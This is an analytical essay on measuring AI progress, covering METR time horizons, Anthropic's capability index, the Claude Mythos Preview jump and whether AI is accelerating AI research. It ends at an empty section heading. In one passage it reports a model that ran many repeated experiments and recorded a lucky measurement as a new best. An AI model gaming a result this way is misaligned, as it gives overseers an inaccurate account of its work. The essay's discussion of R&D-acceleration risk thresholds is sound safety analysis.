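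The third row shows how a few tasks can produce a jump. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. The new model improved sharply on four of them.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Solving contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
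| A small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because the model is generally good at tasks where the aim is to maximize a number.

With all tasks included, the horizon rose about 2.4-fold between the two models. Leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by no more than about 10 percent for most models. If that holds for Claude Opus 4.5, the rise on private tasks was only about 1.5-fold. The models came out two and a half months apart, and a doubling time of 3.5 months implies 1.6-fold growth over that period. The apparent jump above the trend therefore depends on a handful of public tasks.

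### Few and noisy human times

The original study used more than 800 timed human attempts, but many were at tasks that take seconds. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and only 286 succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead. Most of the longest tasks have only estimates, and those tasks matter most for measuring the newest models.

METR found that about 80 percent of the times individual people took were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked there partly because someone overestimated their length, which would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

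METR uses only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes people, which can make its time horizons too short. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

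The doubling time is much more robust than any single horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

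However, an error that grows with task length would affect the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. In a reply to critics that METR published, one of the study's lead researchers accepts a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. If METR has misjudged the lengths of the longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. The long-run trend is less vulnerable to this error because it covers tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000.

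### The November 2026 update

In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set.

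The exponential trend continued. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The 3.6-month doubling time in the table above comes from the same report.

That roughly matches a projection from the older measurements. Starting from 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon should have reached about 40 hours by the end of August, when Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the 16-hour figure was only a lower bound and had a wide interval.

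The update also adds a capability index, the MCI, which METR fits with its own statistical model. The index gives METR another way to compare models, but it still requires tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. Timing three people on each of 100 week-long tasks would take about 12,000 hours, nearly five times the total for the original study, and many of the attempts would fail. If METR estimates task lengths instead, it has to accept larger errors on the long tasks, which now matter most.

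The other difficulty is scoring, because people have to judge whether a research plan is good, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs faster. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Human judgements are slow to collect and can change as reviewers come to expect more of AI.

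### Whether the tasks resemble real work

People often share METR's chart to suggest that AI could soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart, and a common objection is that its tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and knowledge that builds up over months.

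METR agrees with much of this. It says a two-hour task in its set is one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on real tasks from METR's own software. A model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes based on maintainers' times.

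Time horizons also vary by type of task. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

METR defends the trend partly by comparing tidy and messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This is useful evidence, though even the messier tasks had results a computer could score. In its reply to critics, METR gives up any claim to precision about single models but stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

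Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the chart badly misrepresents what AI can do. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

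The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. If the working week given for GPT-6 Astra means a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, its 80 percent horizon should be 10 hours or less, because 80 percent horizons have been at most a quarter as long as 50 percent horizons. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

These gaps are still large, but two differences in method could explain much of them. First, if the companies measure a task by how long it would take their own staff rather than contractors, the contractors' slower pace alone could produce a gap of 5 to 18 times.

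The second objection, which Naam also discusses, is that some tasks may be impossible. Suppose that nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks that employees assign, perhaps because the instructions are wrong. A model would then have to succeed at 94 percent of the remaining tasks to reach 80 percent overall. For the model in the worked example, which has a two-hour horizon, this would cut the measured 80 percent horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5 minutes.

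Neither explanation helps a company that wants to hand over real work, because its staff do know their projects and sometimes give bad instructions. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. This is harder to explain by differences in method, because constant differences should not change the growth rate. Employees may have given the better models harder tasks of the same length, or progress on checkable tasks may carry over slowly to other work, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which.

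### Testing AI research directly

Some AI research work, such as making a training program run faster, has a clear score, and some does not. On work with a clear score, models now do too well for the existing tests to measure further gains. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model had saturated the company's automated AI research tasks.

Anthropic also gave the model an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights to find. Claude Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Because the work was unpublished, the models could not have read the answers, which makes this a better test of discovery than the saturated tasks. But the test is very small. If the newer model found the same two insights and two more, the models differed on only two, and chance alone would favor the same model on both half the time. The task also didn't test whether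 the models could choose a worthwhile research question, because the original researchers had already chosen it.

METR's November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work. Newsroom America reports that the METR researchers who scored the results considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

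Models have nonetheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If METR still has no use for the designs, the bar must be lower than the standard it would need a colleague to meet. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

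The weak skills are therefore the ones that can't be scored quickly and reliably, such as judging an argument or designing a test from which researchers would learn something new. Choosing a research direction is another, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

A longer time horizon is limited evidence about how much research AI can automate. METR pointed out in a reply to critics that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, so each one may take a person longer to resolve.

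## Claude Mythos Preview: outlier, step or faster trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The new model scored so far above Anthropic's earlier trend that the company investigated whether AI had begun to double the pace of its own development. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The scores alone were not enough to determine whether the model was an outlier, a level shift or the start of faster progress.

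The size of the jump varied widely between tests. In a test of turning known Firefox bugs into complete attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.8 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 72 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without web search, compared with a previous best of 46.4 percent. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, estimates that this score put the model only about five weeks ahead of the trend.

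### How the AECI works

Anthropic measures overall progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines Epoch AI's public scores with Anthropic's internal results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Only a few models have scores on both kinds of benchmark, so the two sets of scores are weakly linked.

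Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. The interval for Mythos Preview was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

Anthropic published the results as a chart, so outsiders have to read the values off it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecast essay from May 2026, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161.

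*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out a mistake in that first chart. Two models share the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic had set the wrong one to 130. On the corrected chart, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is about 7 points instead of 8, and Anthropic's earlier trend is 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7. The mistake therefore seems to have stretched the scale by about 15 percent. This doesn't change the ratio between two slopes, because it multiplies both by the same amount.

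### Two breakpoints, two answers

To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic took each model's best result and kept only the models that had set a new company record. It then fitted one line to the scores before a breakpoint and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The essay gives the slopes for two of these breakpoints.

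| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubles the ratio, although the scores are the same in both rows. If the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on a single new model released 61 days later. That is a sixth of a year, so a one-point error in its score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. If the breakpoint is at Opus 4.5, the later line covers 134 days and includes two new models, so the same error changes the slope by less than 3 points a year.

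The announcement date matters just as much. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the later slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9. If it had announced the model a month earlier, the ratio would have been 8.4.

A high ratio is also consistent with either a step or a faster trend. On the corrected scale, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models. The line rises 2.3 points in the 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview was 8.1 points above the line's value on the day Opus 4.6 came out. A rise of 8.1 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate. The ratio would be the same if progress returned to the old rate right after Mythos Preview.

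### Anthropic's checks and the choice of benchmarks

Anthropic tested whether the bend depended on particular data by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, recalculating the ratio each time. It also refitted the index for each earlier release using only the data available on that date. This second check matters because a new model might always appear to break the trend at first, before researchers have enough hard benchmarks to place it accurately on the index.

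Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under these tests, but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods. These statements can both be true if the bend kept appearing but varied in size. The tests therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview was above the trend more strongly than any particular ratio.

Anthropic was most concerned about its choice of benchmarks. It used the ones its staff regularly track, and a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently done better on software benchmarks than their general scores would suggest, so an index with many software tests would favour them. This would distort the slope only if Mythos Preview benefited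 more than its predecessors did, because a constant advantage would raise the scores of all Anthropic's models equally.

Two estimates of the model's hacking ability show how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks from software flaws, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend. *How good is Mythos?* combined a different set, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft, and found a lead of about three weeks, with an upper estimate of 2.6 months. The Firefox results suggest that the model had improved most at building attacks, so a set of tests that concentrates on this skill will show a larger jump.

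The comparison also depends on whose trend is used. Epoch AI's public index doesn't include Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score from the benchmarks that Anthropic and Epoch AI have in common. The estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, and the plausible range was from one month behind to almost four months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead.

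By the same analysis, the model is 5 to 7 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend on the AECI. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's position before the jump. In Epoch AI's September data, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when the trend for all developers was at 157.1, so Anthropic's best model was nearly two months behind. Mythos Preview moved the company from slightly behind that trend to slightly ahead of it.

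Anthropic's own trend is still the right baseline for judging whether work inside the company had sped up, and Mowshowitz also prefers to compare Claude models with each other. The jump was much smaller for the frontier as a whole. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later, and it scored 161.7 on the public index, slightly above both estimates for Mythos Preview.

Even the lead of one or two months may come partly from how the analysis dates models. It dates other models from their public release, but Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it to selected partners. If Anthropic had released the same model to everyone two months later, the model's lead on the public index would have disappeared, and its lead over Anthropic's own trend would have shrunk from five months to about three.

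### Why Anthropic denied that AI had doubled the pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The speed-up must be caused by AI, so faster progress from hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't count. A slope ratio close to 1 would have ruled out a doubling, but the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so Anthropic had to examine the causes. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

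Anthropic's most direct evidence that people made the advances behind the jump comes from interviews with the staff involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Outsiders can't verify this because Anthropic hasn't published the details, which it says are too sensitive, although it gave external reviewers more information. The interviews could also miss some of AI's contribution, because researchers may remember who had the main idea but not how much time AI saved them on smaller tasks.

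Anthropic also argues that the bend is little evidence of Mythos Preview's own effect on research, because any AI help in building the model must have come mostly from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own help would show up only in later models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from earlier models.

The other two reasons concern staff's use of the model. Staff reported becoming about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimates that this raised the overall pace of progress less than twofold. Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked mainly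 at claims of success, so it could have missed useful contributions that nobody reported.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 staff members, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also described some of the model's mistakes. In one case, after making a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, and recorded an unusually lucky measurement as a new best.

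Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview could not do a researcher's whole job. The evidence about what caused the jump is weaker because it depends mostly on interviews that outsiders can't examine.

### What each reading predicted

Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster progress would continue. Later models could help decide between the three explanations, because each implies different scores for them. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead (5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). The table shows how far Anthropic's best new model should score above or below Mythos Preview under each explanation.

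| Time since Mythos Preview | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (early July 2026) | −2.4 | +3.4 | +7.2 |
| 6 months (early October 2026) | +1.0 | +6.8 | +14.4 |
| 12 months (April 2027) | +7.8 | +13.6 | +28.8 |

If Mythos Preview was an outlier, Anthropic would not set a new record until about September. The level-shift column uses the old rate of 13.6 points a year, and the last column uses 28.8 points a year, the slope from the more conservative of the two breakpoints. That slope comes from the first chart. On the corrected scale, it would be about 25 points a year, or 6.3 points in three months.

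A clear new record within three months, by July, would count against the outlier explanation. It would be harder to tell a level shift from a slope change by then, because their predictions would differ by only 3 or 4 points, while the 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro on the public index spans almost 6 points. By October, the two predictions would differ by about 6 to 8 points.

The cause of the jump affects which prediction is most plausible. If Anthropic's researchers found a better training method, they could use it in every later model, which would produce a level shift. An unusually large training run could produce an outlier if the next models were smaller, or a level shift if Anthropic kept building models that large. A lasting slope change needs a continuing cause, such as a steady supply of new research ideas or AI that makes each generation of researchers more productive.

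Some evidence suggests that model size mattered. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models, and puts the probability of a new tier at 85 percent. It also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that training took about 10²⁷ calculations. That would be close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest models, but it could still have been a big increase for Anthropic.

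### Why Claude Opus 4.7 did not settle the matter

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models, which is within the margin of error. Anyone who treated it as the successor to Mythos Preview would have concluded that the Mythos Preview jump was an outlier, because Opus 4.7 was back on that trend line.

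But Opus 4.7 was the successor to Opus 4.6, and Anthropic described it as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview. When a company builds a larger type of model and then updates its smaller one, the smaller one can stay on its old trend whether or not the larger type keeps improving. Only another model at least as large as Mythos Preview would be a fair test of whether the larger type keeps improving. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored below Mythos Preview when it came out on 28 May, according to Anthropic (2026), but it too belonged to the smaller line.

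Opus 4.7 also came too early to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February, only seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out. Much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably complete when they got access, so any faster research after that might have added very little to its score.

Under Anthropic's method, Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio either, since the calculation leaves out models that don't set a record. This avoids mistaking a smaller model for a slowdown, but a disappointing release also can't lower the ratio, so it can stay high until another model sets a record.

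Opus 4.7's ordinary score does provide some evidence about the cause. If Anthropic had found a training method that helped models of every size, and had found it in time to use on Opus 4.7, that model should also have scored well above the old trend. Its score fits better with Mowshowitz's view that Mythos Preview did well because it could make use of its greater size. The other possibility is that the new methods came too late for Opus 4.7.

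Epoch AI's public index also shows no sign of faster progress in the Opus line. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9, about one point more than Opus 4.6, while the trend for all developers rose by 2.7 points between the two releases. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference between them could be noise.

### From index points to an 87-hour time horizon

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the AECI jump into a 50 percent time horizon. It starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours and a trend in which horizons doubled every three months. If progress was 4.28 times as fast, horizons would double every 0.7 months, or 2.86 times in the two months between the models. That would give a horizon of 12 × 2^2.86 = 87 hours, more than two working weeks.

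The calculation is correct, but it uses the less stable of the two slope ratios, and small differences in the speed-up become large differences in the horizon. The author had also read an 8-point gain off the chart, which is about six months of progress at the old rate, and noted that this doesn't match the 8.6 months implied by the 4.28-fold speed-up.

| Starting assumption | Progress in two months | Doublings | Time horizon |
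|---|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio of 4.28 | 8.6 months | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| Gain of 8 points | About 6 months | 2 | 48 hours |
| Slope ratio of 1.86 | 3.7 months | 1.24 | 28 hours |

Part of the mismatch probably comes from where the second line starts. If Anthropic joined its two lines at the breakpoint, as Ho and colleagues did, the second line starts from the old trend rather than from Opus 4.6's own score. Opus 4.6 was about a point above that trend, so the line must rise by more than the gap between the two models' scores to reach Mythos Preview.

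*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a line relating earlier models' AECI scores to the logarithm of their time horizons, without using slope ratios. From the newer models' AECI scores, it predicts time horizons of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7. The line fits the earlier models very closely, with an R² above 0.99, but both predictions lie beyond the range of the data used to fit it.

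METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes 40 hours but not 87. The 80 percent horizon is easier to check because it falls well within the range of METR's tasks. METR measured it at 3.1 hours, while the line fitted to earlier models predicted 5.5. The final version of Mythos Preview may have been better than the one METR tested, but even the more cautious conversion from the AECI may have been too high.

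The author then explores what would happen if horizons doubled every month from then on. Seven doublings from 87 hours would give more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. The author considers this trend unlikely and warns against putting much confidence in an extrapolation from so little data.

The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, partly because Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of computing power to train it. If so, later models could fall back towards the old trend as spending on computing returned to normal. But the author expected progress to remain faster than before, because Mythos Preview seemed capable enough to help with the research behind its successors.

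## Anthropic after Mythos Preview: whether progress sped up, and why

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not know whether its faster progress would continue. The most thorough answer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The evidence for a lasting speed-up is fairly good, but whether AI caused it is much harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

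### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

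METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

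Even the unredacted report would not have settled everything. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The main public evidence on whether Anthropic's progress sped up is the AECI, the company's capability index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's simpler summary of the result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

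METR's estimate is much steadier than Anthropic's slope ratios from April because METR had a full year of models after the bend. Anthropic's ratios more than doubled when the breakpoint moved by one model. METR's estimate still depends a lot on how METR does the analysis.

| What varies | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main analysis) | 1.9 |
| Error in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
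| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis raised the same problem about the ECI. The assumption matters more as models approach the maximum score on benchmarks, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

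METR offers two explanations for why the ratio is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are less reliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises almost the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which make up most of the AECI. If it began doing this more in late 2025, the index would bend upwards without any change in the pace of general progress.

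METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence, and METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade.

### What the unreleased models add

By autumn, later public models had shown that Mythos Preview was not an outlier, but they had not ruled out a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with the same rate of progress before and after it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at the public models could argue for this interpretation.

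The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, because they scored higher than a level shift would predict. Including them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The size of the total gain is also evidence against a single step. On METR's chart, the later trend rises about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one rose about 15. If the two lines meet in October 2025, the later trend is about 14 points above the earlier one by October 2026. Mythos Preview was only 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend in April, so a step of that size would explain less than half of the gap.

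But a jump and a faster trend can occur together. In a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One chart has a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which dprkay finds fits the data quite well. Because AI help takes time to show up in new models, another chart delays the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, and the slope then rises to 1.69 times the earlier one.

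These refits suggest that part of the 1.9 comes from a step that may not happen again. If the lasting change is a factor of 1.6 or 1.7, extending METR's line by another year would overestimate Anthropic's progress by several points.

The chart also has fewer independent data points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay thinks each is a version of the same pre-trained model as its public counterpart. If so, they add little new information about the trend.

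The index may also miss some of what the internal models can do. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of them, Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI but scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent on that test, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills.

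Progress in the smaller Opus models has sped up too. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on Anthropic's old trend in April, but dprkay's line through the Opus models alone now rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. This can't last long, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training the Opus models on the output of Mythos models, which would let them catch up, but thinks this is only part of the explanation.

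### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then by this estimate it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The guess applies to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not start growing faster. Hiring is a candidate, which one Anthropic researcher called probably the biggest factor and another put among the top two. A third told METR they favored a non-AI factor, which is redacted.

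One rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. After METR published its report, nostalgebraist pointed out there that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which was the first to train reasoning models at scale with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

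Each company sped up only once. If coding agents had doubled the pace after reasoning models had already doubled it, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up could not simply be the one from reasoning models, arriving a year late. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to help from AI agents, because agents then were not good enough.

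The public data fit this account well. The ECI frontier rose about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, so the industry as a whole did not speed up again when Anthropic did. Anthropic was catching up, and its rate looks less unusual when METR includes other developers' models.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its models' scores began rising faster. This explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic didn't scale up this kind of training until later that year. That is possible, but Anthropic keeps such details confidential.

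METR accepts part of the argument, since its report gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. For METR to be right, the original boost must have faded while AI's contribution grew, and the total must have stayed close to a straight line throughout. This is possible, but the AECI can't show it, and METR's reasons for believing it are among the redacted evidence.

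Data on OpenAI's models give some evidence of a newer speed-up that reinforcement learning can't explain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the text-prediction loss of 13 OpenAI models, a measure that does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This shows that something changed in pre-training at OpenAI, but larger training runs could have caused it as easily as help from AI. It is also not direct evidence about Anthropic.

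Anthropic's progress in 2027 should differ depending on which explanation is right. If the speedup was a late gain from reasoning models, progress should continue steadily at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after its own gain, and may slow as the method becomes more expensive to scale. If AI caused the speedup, better models should speed up research further and progress should keep accelerating, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

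### Computing power for experiments

AI companies need computing power to test ideas on smaller models, as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026) raises another objection to the 80 percent figure on this basis. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

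The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour by people and AI combined, and C is the computing power for experiments. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough check, 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's figure.

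The disagreement is partly about how much of the gain to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI was still an indirect cause of the whole gain. But the distinction between faster researchers and more computers matters for forecasting, because better AI can keep making researchers faster but can't supply the computers. It also matters for regulation, because limits on research computing would be more effective if Tadepalli is right.

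### Anthropic's warning threshold

The cause of any speedup matters because the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires AI itself to have doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the July 2026 version of the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

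METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the public findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

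A strict threshold of two is awkward to apply to an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The public evidence can't distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, and much of the argument about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is over differences smaller than the estimate's margin of error.

### How faster researchers become faster progress

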